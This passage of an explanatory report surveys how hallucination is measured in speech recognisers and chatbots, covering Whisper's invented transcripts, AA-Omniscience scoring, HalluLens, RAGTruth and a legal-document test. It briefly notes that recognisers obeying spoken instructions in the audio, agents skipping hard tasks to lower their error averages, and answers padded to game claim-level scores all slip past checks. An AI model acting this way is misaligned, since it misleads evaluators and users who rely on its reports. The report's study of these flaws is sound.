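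The first and third rows differ greatly in practice. In *Calm-Whisper*, Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025) ran two recognisers on 8,732 short clips of city sounds such as air conditioners. Whisper large-v3 produced text for 99.97% of the clips, while a CTC model did so for 13.52%.

The evidence doesn't show that LLM-based recognisers generally invent the most words, even though they have learned from the most text. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) blanked out 30% of the audio in about 26,000 English recordings and counted the words each model inserted. The small version of Whisper inserted 51,797, about two per recording, and 86% of them were in repetition loops. Whisper large-v3 inserted 10,365. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, which is built on an LLM, inserted 1,353, with 3% in loops. But the two sizes of Granite-Speech, also built on an LLM, inserted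 7,689 and 10,187, about half of them in loops.

Ginjala and colleagues attribute the difference to compression. Granite-Speech compresses the audio heavily before passing it to the LLM, while Qwen3-ASR compresses it only lightly and so keeps more acoustic detail. That is plausible, but the models also had different training data, which the team acknowledges as a confound.

Encoder-only designs avoid some of these errors but can be less accurate overall. wav2vec 2.0 almost never looped, and many of its insertions were phonetic garble that no reader would mistake for a sentence. On the undamaged recordings, however, its word error rate (substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words in the reference transcript) was 32%, against 8% for Whisper large-v3. A model that is poor at predicting which text is likely makes many mistakes that better predictions would prevent.

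### What Whisper writes when nobody speaks

*Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2025) used audio with no speech, where any transcribed words are invented, to avoid arguments about which errors count as hallucinations. The researchers gathered 301,317 files of everyday sounds, artificial noise and silence, excluding music and anything tagged as containing a voice. Whisper large-v3, set to English, wrote letters or digits for 40.3% of the files.

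The invented transcripts were repetitive, and the ten most common outputs accounted for more than half of them. "Thank you" made up about 25% and "thanks for watching" another 10%. Rarer outputs included "subtitles by the amara org community", a credit from a subtitling site.

The length of a clip mattered more than the kind of sound. The team cut or extended 200 files to set lengths, and Whisper invented text for 52.1% of them at 1 second, 11.6% at 10 seconds, 27.4% at 20 and 62.3% at 30. These files were unusually likely to make Whisper invent text, with a rate of 70.5% at their original lengths. At most 31% of the invented transcripts matched the file's original transcript, so the sound alone didn't determine the words. Across six categories of 10-second sounds, from animals to background noise, the rates ranged only from 31.4% to 48.9%. Animal sounds did cause more looping, often of words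 such as "woof".

Other tests of the same model give very different rates, largely because they count different things.

| Test of Whisper large-v3 | Audio | Output counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barański and colleagues | 301,317 everyday sounds, noises and silences | Letters or digits | 40.3% |
| Wang and colleagues | 8,732 city sounds | Anything | 99.97% |
| Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | The same city sounds | Anything left after Whisper's no-speech filter | 76.08% |
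| Zolkepli | 42 clips of room tone | Words | 61.9% |
| Zolkepli | The same 42 clips | Anything, even a lone full stop | 100% |

Barański and colleagues link the stock phrases to Whisper's training on video transcripts. Online videos often end with thanks to the viewer or a subtitler's credit, and a credit can appear on screen while only music is playing. A model trained on music paired with these credits would learn to transcribe music as a credit. The team inferred this link from the phrases and did not examine the training data. Popular AI cautions that a phrase's familiarity does not prove where it came from.

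An earlier experiment supports this explanation. Frieske and Shi (2024), in *Hallucinations in Neural Automatic Speech Recognition*, added mismatched pairs of recordings and transcripts to a set of audiobook recordings, then trained recognisers on it. In one version, many different recordings shared a few unrelated transcripts, much as many different noises might share "thanks for watching". The recogniser trained on this version often wrote those transcripts when given new speech, and its word error rate on clear speech rose from 7.27% to 16.78%.

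Zolkepli approached the question by changing what Whisper had learned. Recognisers rarely train on clips whose correct transcript is empty, because the people who compile speech collections usually cut out the parts without speech. One public version of Whisper whose makers had added such clips wrote words for only 16.7% of the room-tone clips. But it had also become less likely to write anything at all, and correctly transcribed just 41.1% of stock phrases that a synthetic voice did speak, against 69.8% for large-v3.

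Zolkepli then trained 33 pairs of models. Both models in each pair learned from silence and noise with empty transcripts, and one also learned from recordings of the stock phrases. Adding these recordings reduced invented words on real voice-free audio in 31 pairs and improved transcription of the phrases in 32. The best model wrote words for one of the 42 room-tone clips, down from 26. It still wrote words for 47.8% of the real voice-free clips that had been chosen because they caused trouble.

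Experiments on Whisper suggest that both its encoder and its decoder contribute to hallucination. Wang and colleagues disabled three of the decoder's 20 self-attention heads, which relate each new token to the text already written. This cut the hallucination rate on city sounds from 99.97% to 24.10%, but raised the word error rate on clear speech from 2.12% to 3.57%. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) found in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* that the encoder's internal signals contain information about whether a non-speech clip will trigger invented text. Adjusting those signals reduced the hallucination rate for large-v3 from 86.88% to 27.33%.

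### When one phrase sounds like another

A mondegreen is a misheard phrase, such as "kiss this guy" for "kiss the sky". *MondegreensEval* (Kang, 2026) uses 190 pairs of mondegreens and their originals, taken from songs, conversation and prayers, to test whether expectation overrides sound. A synthetic voice reads the mondegreen, and the test checks whether the recogniser writes the more familiar original instead. The two phrases in a pair never sound identical, so the audio always contains some evidence for the words actually spoken.

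The first metric, the Mondegreen Confusion Rate, is the share of these clips for which the output *H* satisfies both conditions:

$$d(H,\text{original}) < d(H,\text{mondegreen}) \quad\text{and}\quad d(H,\text{original}) < 0.5$$

Here *d* is the number of character edits needed to turn one text into the other, scaled for length. The second condition excludes garbled output that resembles neither phrase. The other metric, the log-probability bias, compares the probabilities that the model gives to the two phrases for the same audio:

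$$\text{bias} = \log P(\text{original} \mid \text{audio}) - \log P(\text{mondegreen} \mid \text{audio})$$

A positive value means that the model favours the phrase that the voice did not say.

| Model | Confusion, clean audio | Confusion, moderate noise (5 dB) | Confusion, heavy noise (−5 dB) | Pairs with positive bias, clean audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 8.4% | 8.9% | 17.9% | 76% |
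| Whisper medium | 8.4% | 12.1% | 20.5% | 80% |
| Whisper small | 8.4% | 11.6% | 18.4% | 76% |
| Whisper base | 8.4% | 14.2% | 13.2% | – |
| Whisper tiny | 8.9% | 10.0% | 11.1% | 72% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 4.7% | 9.5% | 0.5% | – |

Whisper's confusion was higher in heavy noise than in clean audio at every model size, as the tug-of-war account predicts. It was also concentrated among the pairs that sound most alike.

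The comparison with wav2vec 2.0, included as a model without a language-model decoder, is less convincing. On clean audio the gap is 16 pairs against 9. In moderate noise wav2vec 2.0 made slightly more confusions than Whisper large-v3, so some of what the metric counts must be ordinary mishearing. In heavy noise its figure was 0.5% only because its output was too garbled to count.

The bias figures are also hard to reconcile with the confusion rates. By the bias metric, Whisper medium favours the wrong phrase for 80% of pairs, but it writes something closer to that phrase for only 8.4%. Kang regards the bias as a tendency that often does not lead to an error. The metric may also partly reflect spelling and length, because unusual words can take more tokens, and every extra token lowers a phrase's total probability.

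*OWLS* (2025) gives a more extreme example of expectation shaping how a recogniser transcribes a sound. The researchers gave models Afrikaans recordings tagged as English. For a sentence beginning "Vir daardie rede" ("for that reason"), the largest model wrote "For the ordinary, the oasis varies between the oasis and the oasis." The output follows some of the sounds and is almost grammatical, but its meaning is unrelated to what was said.

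### Loops, translations and obeyed instructions

OpenAI's paper introducing Whisper, *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), already listed repetition loops, missing words at the beginning or end of a segment, and transcripts entirely unrelated to the audio. Larger models confused similar-sounding words less often, but these other errors were more persistent.

A repetition loop can keep going because the decoder uses the text it has already repeated to predict what comes next. By default, Whisper also passes text from one segment to the next, so a wrong phrase can cause errors in later segments. Real speech can also set off a loop. In one case reported by Ginjala and colleagues, a speaker said that "boyd was not always popular with rank and file officers", and Whisper large-v3 wrote "the 1st day of the 1st day of the 1st day of".

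Newer recognisers for long recordings still loop, repeating the same words. *Murmur* (2026) ran VibeVoice-ASR on whole meetings and found loops in 16 of 84 runs on one collection and 5 of 48 on another, but never in a recording shorter than 30 minutes. The model could loop on a recording in one run and not in the next. Penalising repetition did not reliably prevent loops without harming good transcripts.

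LLM-based recognisers also make errors that come from the LLM's wider abilities. Kuang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied four such recognisers in *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR*. When a speaker mixed Mandarin and English, a recogniser might translate part of the sentence instead of transcribing it. When a recording contained the words "please translate", it might carry out the request instead of writing it down. Some outputs also repeated in loops or left out most of what the speaker had said. Kuang and colleagues call all of these hallucinations, but under a definition based on unsupported content, dropping a passage is a separate kind of error because it adds nothing.

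### Letting the sound break near-ties

Kuang and colleagues' remedy gives the audio more say when the recogniser is nearly undecided. At each step the method keeps only the tokens whose probability is close to that of the likeliest token, *y*\*:

$$C_t(\delta) = \{\, y : \log p_t(y) \ge \log p_t(y^{*}) - \delta \,\}$$

With δ at 0.60, a token needs at least 54.9% of the top token's probability to qualify. If the top token has a probability of 50%, another token needs about 27%. The method then averages the audio signals, giving more weight to those the model is attending to, uses the LLM's output layer to score how well each qualifying token fits them, and chooses the best fit. Usually only the top token qualifies, so the output stays the same.

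The team followed up 3,997 detected failures in which the method had changed the output. Of these, 28.8% became faithful transcripts, with at most 10% of the content wrong, 52.0% became ordinary recognition errors, and the rest were still hallucinations. Faithful repairs were much more common for synthetic speech (51.5%) than for the collection built from recorded speech (17.3%). These figures don't measure how often the failures happen in normal use, because the team had selected recordings on which each model already failed.

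The method barely affected accuracy on ordinary speech. But when the team removed the probability limit and used the acoustic score to choose from the whole vocabulary, the word error rate rose by more than 600 percentage points. The score can help choose between two plausible words, but it can't produce a usable transcript by itself.

### Removing the silence first

The most common precaution is a voice activity detector, a small program that detects speech and passes only those stretches to the recogniser. Barański and colleagues added noises to recordings of speech and found loops or known stock phrases in 21.3% of Whisper's transcripts. A detector called Silero reduced this to 0.2% and cut the word error rate from 104.8% to 8.0%. (The rate can exceed 100% because inserted words count as errors.) An older detector, WebRTC, reduced the share of transcripts with loops or stock phrases only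 to 12.5%.

The detector still mistakes some noise for speech. Wang and colleagues report that Silero classified only 61% of clips correctly in a collection of environmental sounds. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala tested the detector in *WhisperX* (2023), a system that cuts audio into speech segments before Whisper transcribes it. With this detector, Whisper wrote text for an average of 5.24% of non-speech clips across three collections, down from about 47%. A detector set too strictly removes quiet voices.

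*Removing Speech, Keeping Activities* (2026), a study of sound monitoring for assisted living, reports 138 stretches of real recordings in which three speech detectors agreed that there was no speech. Whisper still wrote words for 94.9% of them, so the detectors would have helped to prevent these errors.

Removing silence does not prevent errors that begin in speech. When a speaker said "perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys", Whisper large-v3 wrote "perhaps we should just go and see what happens", and no detector would have cut that recording, because it contained speech. The same is true of mondegreens, unwanted translations and cases where the model follows a spoken instruction instead of transcribing it. Shorter segments make some repetition loops less likely, but *WhisperX* still produced more repetition than wav2vec 2.0.

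### Evidence in the input

A chatbot that invents an obscure person's birthday may never have been given the date, and grading that rewards guesses discourages abstaining. But the recogniser that transcribed "grow sea monkeys" as something else had the speaker's words in its input. In this respect it is more like a program summarising a document, and Kalai and Vempala saw no statistical reason for a model doing that to contradict its source.

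Because of this difference, better use of the recording can correct many transcription errors without teaching the model any new facts, and someone who doubts a sentence can replay the audio. But if noise or a dropout has destroyed the words, the recogniser lacks the evidence too, and an accurate transcript would mark the passage as inaudible.

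## How is hallucination measured in written answers?

Evaluators usually test written answers in one of two ways. Some ask the model short questions with known answers, without giving it access to sources. Others split a longer text into statements and check each one against a document or a reference work.

### Questions answered from memory

AA-Omniscience, which the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis launched in November 2025, tests what a model can recall without documents or a search tool. Each question has a short, exact answer, such as a name, date or number, and covers one of 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities.

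A software agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 drafted the original 6,000 questions for *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) from authoritative sources, then revised or discarded the unclear ones. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many right answers, so the agent narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It dropped a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified, because the answer depends on one web page rather than on knowledge of Python. The team also tested models from many labs to make sure the questions were hard. The scores therefore describe performance on difficult specialist questions, and a model should do better on most everyday questions.

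The model is told to give only the answer, and that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly. A second model then grades each reply as one of four outcomes. Jackson and colleagues illustrate these outcomes with a question about the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place.

| Outcome | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Matches the answer key | "24.8" |
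| Partially correct | Accurate, but at the wrong level of detail | "25" |
| Incorrect | Contradicts the key or differs in meaning | "28.0 million Btu per short ton" |
| Not attempted | Says it does not know or needs more context | "I'm not certain of the exact value" |

Borderline answers need further rules. If a model answers that it does not know who proposed a thought experiment but names two candidates, the answer counts as not attempted. If the answer key has NumPy version 1.5.0 and the model writes "1.5", the answer counts as incorrect, although few programmers would call it fabricated. Some of the published grading rules also conflict. They grade "100.2 million" as correct when the key has 100 million, but "28.1 million" as only partially correct when the key has 28. A height of 1.75 metres is correct when the key has 1.73. Such cases are probably uncommon, but they mean that "incorrect"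 only approximates "hallucinated".

### Three scores from the same answers

Let *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* be the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted answers. Artificial Analysis computes three scores from them:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{c+p+i+a}$$

$$\text{net score} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

The net score adds a point for each correct answer and subtracts one for each incorrect answer, on a scale from −100 to 100. Kalai and colleagues' scheme includes the same one-point deduction, under which guessing raises the expected score only if the guess is more likely to be right than wrong. However, the AA-Omniscience prompt does not state the deduction, so it gives a model no exact confidence threshold for answering.

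The hallucination rate has a different denominator from the other two scores. It is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of all answers that were not correct.

In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of the test, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led in December 2026 with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67 at its maximum effort setting. Out of every 100 questions, it therefore answered 79 correctly and 79 − 67 = 12 incorrectly. The other 9 answers were partially correct or not attempted. The hallucination rate is 12 out of 21, or about 57%. (Because the published figures are rounded, the true rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 63%.)

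When Fable 5.2 did not give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 57% of the time instead of declining to answer. But 12% of all its answers were false.

A weaker model can have a much lower hallucination rate. In November 2025, Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model also made by Anthropic, had the lowest rate of all the models tested, at 26%, but its accuracy was 16%. Out of every 100 questions, it answered 16 correctly and about 22 incorrectly, which is 26% of the remaining 84.

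| Per 100 questions | Claude Fable 5.2 (December 2026) | Claude 4.5 Haiku (November 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 79 | 16 |
| Incorrect | 12 | 22 |
| Partially correct or not attempted | 9 | 62 |
| Net score | 67 | −6 |
| Hallucination rate | 57% | 26% |
| Incorrect, out of correct and incorrect answers | 13% | 58% |

The two models took different versions of the test, so the table illustrates the formulas but does not compare the models exactly. Still, the last two rows rank the models in opposite orders. Someone deciding whether to believe a definite answer needs the last row. The hallucination rate is more useful to someone building a system that searches the web whenever the model says it is unsure, because such a system depends on the model saying so instead of giving a wrong answer. Jackson and colleagues suggest models with low accuracy and low hallucination rates for this purpose.

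The hallucination rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose that, out of every 100 questions, Fable 5.2 learned the answer to one it had previously declined. It would have 80 correct answers and the same 12 incorrect ones, and its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 60%. If it instead learned the answer to a question it had been getting wrong, the rate would fall to 55%.

This also affects Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a composite score for general ability that includes the test. Accuracy on the test has a weight of 10% in the index, and the share of non-hallucinated answers (1 minus the hallucination rate) has a weight of 5%. In the example, the extra correct answer would add 0.10 points and the higher hallucination rate would subtract about 0.14, so the model would score lower after replacing "I don't know" with a correct answer. Real upgrades change many answers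 at once, so this loss may never be visible on its own, but it is a good reason not to use the hallucination rate as the only target.

A weakness of the net score is that a model can earn 0 by declining every question. That score would have ranked fourth out of 36 models in November 2025. No model did this, and the most cautious declined 58% of the questions. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version could deduct half a point for an error instead of a whole point. A model that answered every question and got half of them right would then score 25 instead of 0.

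A net score also does not show how often a model is wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48 in October 2026, which a model could reach with 48 correct answers and no errors, or with 74 correct answers and 26 errors. Anyone comparing models needs at least two of the three scores.

### Version 1.1 and the scores since

On 27 October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the original question set with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000. The firm removed the 600 questions it had published in 2025, along with "saturated" questions, which had become so easy that they no longer separated the models. It also added new questions, corrected ambiguous or faulty ones, and changed the grader from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

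Removing easy questions affects the three scores differently. If the firm removed 20 of the 79 questions that Fable 5.2 answered correctly, the model's accuracy would fall from 79% to 74% and its net score from 67 to 59. Its hallucination rate would stay at 57%, because that rate excludes correct answers. The rate therefore has the advantage of not depending on how many easy questions a test contains.

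The revision lowered models' scores by only 2 points on average, with a median fall of 0.6 points. Artificial Analysis warns against comparing scores across the two versions directly, but the revision cannot explain how much the best scores have risen. In November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus led with a net score of 4.8, and Artificial Analysis' launch article, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), reported that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. Opus 5.5 led with 48 when version 1.1 came out, and Fable 5.2 had reached 67 by December.

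Most of this improvement seems to come from models knowing more answers, rather than guessing less when they do not know. In the 2025 results, GPT-5 at high effort tied for the best accuracy, 39%, and had a hallucination rate of 81%, so it was wrong on about 49% of the questions. Fable 5.2 is wrong on 12%. It would be wrong on about 17% if it had GPT-5's hallucination rate but kept its own accuracy, and on about 35% if it had GPT-5's accuracy but kept its own hallucination rate. The best-informed models still often guess when they do not know the answer.

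Other models guess far less. The lowest hallucination rate in December was 4%, shared by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. These two models must have been wrong on no more than about 4% of all the questions, whatever their accuracy. LFM3-1.7B had the third-lowest rate, at 8%. It has only 1.7 billion parameters, too few to store many specialist facts, so its low rate must come largely from declining to answer.

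Within the Fable 5.2 family, accuracy rose slightly with more effort, but guessing did not clearly change. The two settings below the maximum had accuracies of 78% and 77% and net scores of 65 and 64. These figures give hallucination rates of about 59% and 57%, a difference that rounding could explain.

Artificial Analysis has released a new public sample of questions. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions correlated at 0.991, and the public scores averaged 0.2 points lower. The firm chose the public questions to produce this match, so the agreement does not show that the models had not been trained on test questions. If public scores later rose above private ones, that would suggest that developers had started training on the public questions.

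The test uses only English questions, and many of the sources come from the United States, Britain and other English-speaking countries. GPT-5 wrote the original questions, which might favour related models. The answers are only a few words long, so the test cannot detect a model that gives the right date but adds invented details. It also excludes web search, which many people's chatbots now use.

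### Questions about things that do not exist

*HalluLens*, the set of tests from Bang and colleagues, includes a memory test called PreciseWikiQA. It generates new Wikipedia questions for each evaluation, so that developers cannot train on the answers. Because the model has probably seen Wikipedia, Bang and colleagues call a reply of "I don't know" a false refusal. Their hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model attempted. The share of all questions it answers correctly is then

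$$\text{correct} = (1-\text{false refusal rate})\times(1-\text{hallucination rate})$$

In the 2025 results, GPT-4o refused 4.1% of the questions and was wrong on 45.2% of those it answered. Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, refused 56.8% and was wrong on 26.8% of those it answered. By the AA-Omniscience formula, the same answers would give GPT-4o a hallucination rate of about 91% and Llama about 17%. GPT-4o has the higher rate by both measures, but the gap is four times as wide with the AA-Omniscience formula.

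Another *HalluLens* test asks about things that do not exist. Bang and colleagues make some by recombining parts of real names, so a model might have to describe a plausible-sounding plant, bacterium or medicine. For others, they have LLMs invent businesses, products and events, and then search the web to check that nothing of that name exists. The score is the false acceptance rate, the share of questions to which the model replies as though the thing were real.

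Scoring this test requires no answer key, as with a recording that contains no speech. A model that replied "I have never heard of that" to every question would get a perfect score here but do badly on PreciseWikiQA, so the two tests work better together.

### Checking a text claim by claim

Most chatbot answers are longer than a name or a date and mix true statements with false ones. To grade them, an evaluator usually splits the text into separate claims, looks for evidence on each one, and labels the claim as supported, contradicted or not mentioned. LLMs now do much of this work.

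Suppose that a council posts this notice about an imaginary library:

> Marsh Lane Library in Leeds opened in 1962. It closes on Mondays. The council will repair the roof in May, and the upstairs reading room will be shut during the work.

A model summarises it as follows:

Marsh Lane Library in Leeds opened in 1926. It closes on Mondays. The council will repair the roof in May for £40,000.

The evaluator finds six claims and checks them twice, first against the notice and then against outside sources. Suppose these sources agree with the notice but contain nothing about the cost.

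| Claim | According to the notice | According to outside sources |
|---|---|---|
| The library is in Leeds | Supported | True |
| Leeds is in Yorkshire | Not mentioned | True |
| The library opened in 1926 | Contradicted | False |
| It closes on Mondays | Supported | True |
| The council will repair the roof in May | Supported | True |
| The repair will cost £40,000 | Not mentioned | Unknown |

The opening year is wrong by either standard. The remark about Yorkshire counts as hallucinated only if the notice is the standard. The outside sources cannot disprove the cost, so Liu and colleagues' formula would not count it as hallucinated.

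Evaluators then have to turn the labels into a rate, and this one summary can produce at least five.

| What the evaluator counts | Divided by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that outside sources show to be false | All claims | 1 of 6 (17%) |
| Words that the notice does not support | All words | 10 of 29 (34%) |
| Claims that the notice does not support | All claims | 3 of 6 (50%) |
| Sentences with an unsupported claim | All sentences | 2 of 3 (67%) |
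| Summaries with an unsupported claim | All summaries | 1 of 1 (100%) |

Published tests use different units to measure hallucination. *BigLaw Bench Hallucinations*, a 2024 test from Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, divides the number of sentences containing a hallucinated claim by the total number of sentences. Agnimo and colleagues count whole responses instead.

Different evaluators can also split the same answer into different numbers of claims. If an evaluator counts "the library has opened" and "it opened in 1926" as two claims instead of one, the first is supported, so the rate of unsupported claims falls from 50% to 43% with no change to the text. A model that pads its answer with obvious truths lowers its rate in the same way.

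Omissions don't affect any of the five rates. The summary leaves out the notice's warning that the reading room will be shut in May, so a reader who relied on the summary might make a wasted trip. A summary consisting only of "It closes on Mondays" would contain no hallucination.

Bang and colleagues address part of this problem in LongWiki, the long-answer test in *HalluLens*. The model writes about a subject from Wikipedia, and an LLM extracts the claims and checks them against Wikipedia's text. If *S* of the answer's *N* claims have support, the scores are

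$$P = \frac{S}{N}, \qquad R = \min\!\left(\frac{S}{32},\,1\right), \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Precision, *P*, is the share of an answer's claims that are supported. Recall, *R*, is the number of supported claims divided by 32, capped at 1, and *F*₁ is the harmonic mean of the two. An answer with 8 claims, all supported, has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.25 and an *F*₁ of 0.40. An answer with 40 claims, 32 of them supported, has a precision of 0.80, a recall of 1 and an *F*₁ of 0.89.

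The second answer scores more than twice as high despite containing eight unsupported claims. This scoring may suit someone who wants a full biography and will check it, but not someone who will copy the answer into a medical file. The recall term also only counts supported claims. An answer could give 32 minor facts about a politician, omit a fraud conviction, and still get full marks for recall.

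### Labels on individual words

RAGTruth, the human-labelled collection used by Agnimo and colleagues, has labels on the exact words that the source did not support. Its responses come from six LLMs from 2023, which answered questions from supplied passages, summarised news articles, and described businesses from structured data such as opening hours.

The annotators gave each marked stretch of text one of four labels: evident conflict with the source, subtle conflict, evident baseless addition, or subtle baseless addition. In the library summary, they would mark "1926" as an evident conflict and "at a cost of £40,000" as an evident baseless addition. They would also mark "a city in Yorkshire", but the collection separately flags additions that happen to be true so that later users can exclude them.

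Of the 17,790 responses, 43% contained at least one marked stretch. The proportion was about 29% for answers to questions, 30% for news summaries and 69% for descriptions of businesses. Blank entries in the business records caused some of the errors. If a record left the entry for outdoor seating empty, a model might write that the restaurant had none, and the annotators marked that as unsupported.

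Annotators agreed 92% of the time on whether a response contained a hallucination, but only 79% of the time on exactly which words were hallucinated. In the library example, one person might mark "1926" and another "opened in 1926". A word-level rate therefore reflects some disagreement about where a hallucination starts and ends, as well as about facts.

The models that wrote these responses are long out of date, so the 43% is no guide to current ones. The labels are still useful for training and testing software that detects hallucinations, because they mark where each hallucination starts and ends.

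### Legal work that one invention can sink

Models now write whole documents from large sets of files, and many tests of such work would miss invented details. In GDP.pdf, a test on long professional documents, the LLM judge receives the answer and one grading criterion at a time, but not the source document. An invented detail that no criterion covers does not affect the score. In AA-Briefcase, a test of office projects, the judges who apply the grading criteria do not see the source files either. They are told to check whether citations are present, specific and well formed, so a convincing false citation could pass.

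Artificial Analysis runs a stricter test called Harvey LAB-AA, based on a benchmark from Harvey. It contains 120 private tasks from 24 areas of legal practice. For each task, an AI agent reads the case documents without internet access and produces work such as a memo, a summary of a witness's testimony or a marked-up contract. Three LLM judges grade the result against 44 to 90 pass-or-fail criteria.

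In the original version of the test, the main score was the share of tasks in which the work met every criterion. Artificial Analysis reported that Claude Fable 5 led at launch with 14.2%, so even the best model failed at least one criterion on about six tasks out of seven. Work can fail a task by leaving out a required point, so the criteria detect omissions that checking each claim would miss.

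Version 1.1 added a penalty for hallucination. In studies that Harvey ran, legal experts choosing between two otherwise thorough documents named hallucinations as a main reason for their preference. A task now scores zero if the work contains even one material hallucination, however many criteria it meets. Otherwise, the score is the share of judges who passed the work on every criterion, so a memo that two of the three judges pass on everything scores two-thirds.

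The check covers three kinds of statement:

- statements that contradict the case documents
- content that the work attributes to a document which does not contain it
- specific claims about the case that have no basis anywhere in the files.

The check has two stages. An LLM first lists suspected false statements and quotes the evidence for each. A second, sceptical pass then compares each suspicion with the same files and upholds it, dismisses it or merges it with another. It also reconsiders whether each one is material or minor, and minor ones do not affect the score. This design should reduce false alarms, which is important when a single one can erase the score for an entire task. However, the second stage cannot add suspicions, so it will not catch inventions that the first stage missed.

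The lowest average on Artificial Analysis's current leaderboard is 0.03 material hallucinations per task, shared by GPT-6.2 Astra at medium effort, GPT-6.2 Sol at high effort and Astra for Law 6.2 at maximum effort. If the check covered all 120 tasks, each model made three or four material hallucinations in the whole test. The 0.03 figure is an average per document, so it cannot be compared with a percentage of claims or sentences.

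OpenAI makes both GPT-6.2 models and GPT-6 Sol, the LLM that checks for hallucinations. Artificial Analysis chose GPT-6 Sol after comparing it with alternatives. Artificial Analysis also tested whether the three judges that apply the criteria favour models from their own families and found minimal bias, but that test did not cover the hallucination check. GPT-6 Sol might miss the kinds of mistake that related models make, so it would be useful to have a model from another company check the same documents.

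Abandoned tasks score zero on the main measure, but Artificial Analysis leaves them out of the average number of hallucinations. An agent that gave up on the hardest tasks could therefore have a low average partly because it never wrote the documents in which it was most likely to invent something.

The check also covers only the facts of the case, not the law. It does not check citations to statutes or earlier judgments, so a memo that cites a court case that never took place would not lose its marks under the hallucination rule unless it also misdescribed the files. Lawyers would still have to look up every citation themselves.

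## How is hallucination measured in transcripts?

Word error rate (WER), the usual score for a speech recogniser, counts every changed word but does not distinguish invented words from misheard ones. Researchers have proposed several ways to count invented words separately, but these often give different results for the same transcript.

### Word error rate

To count the errors, software lines up the output with the reference transcript in the way that needs the fewest edits. With *S* substituted, *D* deleted and *I* inserted words, and *N* words in the reference, the formula is

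$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Suppose a patient says "I can not rotate my neck" and the recogniser writes "I can rotate my neck". Omitting one of the six words gives a WER of 17% but reverses the meaning. Koudounas, La Quatra and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Benchmark for Speech Foundation Models*, found this error in the output of Phi-4-Multimodal, an LLM-based recogniser from Microsoft.

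A high WER can also be harmless. One of their artificial test pairs turns "They joined us for dinner" into "They came over to eat with us". The alignment with the fewest edits keeps "they", substitutes four words and inserts two. Six edits to a five-word reference give a WER of 120%, although the meaning has hardly changed. Recognisers rarely paraphrase this freely, but spelling differences have a similar effect. When Phi-4-Multimodal wrote "i can not breathe" for "i cant breathe", the WER was 67%.

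Readers also don't always prefer the transcript with the lower WER. In *Rethinking Human-Aligned Evaluation*, Sharma, Baneras-Roux and colleagues (2026) showed 119 people a reference transcript from an audiobook and two recognisers' versions of it, and asked which version was better. Where the annotators were unanimous, the version they chose had the lower WER 75.5% of the time. It had the lower character error rate, which is the same calculation applied to letters instead of words, 86.3% of the time.

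LLMs can do better still. Bañeras-Roux, Kumar and colleagues (2026) used a similar collection of French transcripts in *Evaluation of Automatic Speech Recognition Using Generative Large Language Models*. When annotators unanimously preferred one of two transcripts, WER favored the same one in 63% of comparisons and scored the two equally in another 23%. GPT-4.1 chose the same one in 94%. These results support using an LLM to compare transcripts, but they concern which transcript people prefer overall. Sharma and colleagues asked about meaning, fluency and ease of reading together, and their annotators did not hear the audio.

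### Provoking inventions with noise

In January 2024, Frieske and Shi, whose experiment with mismatched training pairs came up earlier, proposed one of the first tests for hallucination in transcripts. They define a hallucination as fluent output whose meaning is unrelated to what the speaker said. This definition excludes mishearings, such as "miller made her" for "millimeter", and repetition loops, which they call oscillations.

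Their test adds noise to recordings that the recogniser normally transcribes well:

1. Transcribe each recording and calculate its WER.
2. If the WER is below 30%, add a second of random noise at the beginning and transcribe the recording again.
3. If the new WER is above 30%, measure how close the output is in meaning to the reference and how fluent it is.
4. Count the output as a hallucination if its cosine similarity to the reference is below 0.2 and its perplexity is below 200.

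Recordings that already have a WER above 30% skip the noise and go straight to the checks on meaning and fluency. For cosine similarity, software converts the two texts into lists of numbers, **o** and **r**, and measures the angle between them. Perplexity measures how predictable a language model finds a text *W* of *n* words:

$$\cos(\mathbf{o},\mathbf{r}) = \frac{\mathbf{o}\cdot\mathbf{r}}{\lVert\mathbf{o}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{r}\rVert}, \qquad \text{PPL}(W) = P(W)^{-1/n}$$

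A cosine near 0 means that the texts are unrelated, and a low perplexity means that the output reads like ordinary language.

The test revealed a weakness that was barely visible in WER. One recogniser had been trained on mismatched pairs, in which each recording had a different, unrelated transcript. Its WER on clear speech was 8.47%, not much above the 7.27% of a recogniser trained without such pairs. But it hallucinated more when the researchers added noise at the start of a recording, while the ordinary recogniser's hallucinations hardly changed. Noise throughout the recording mainly caused mishearings.

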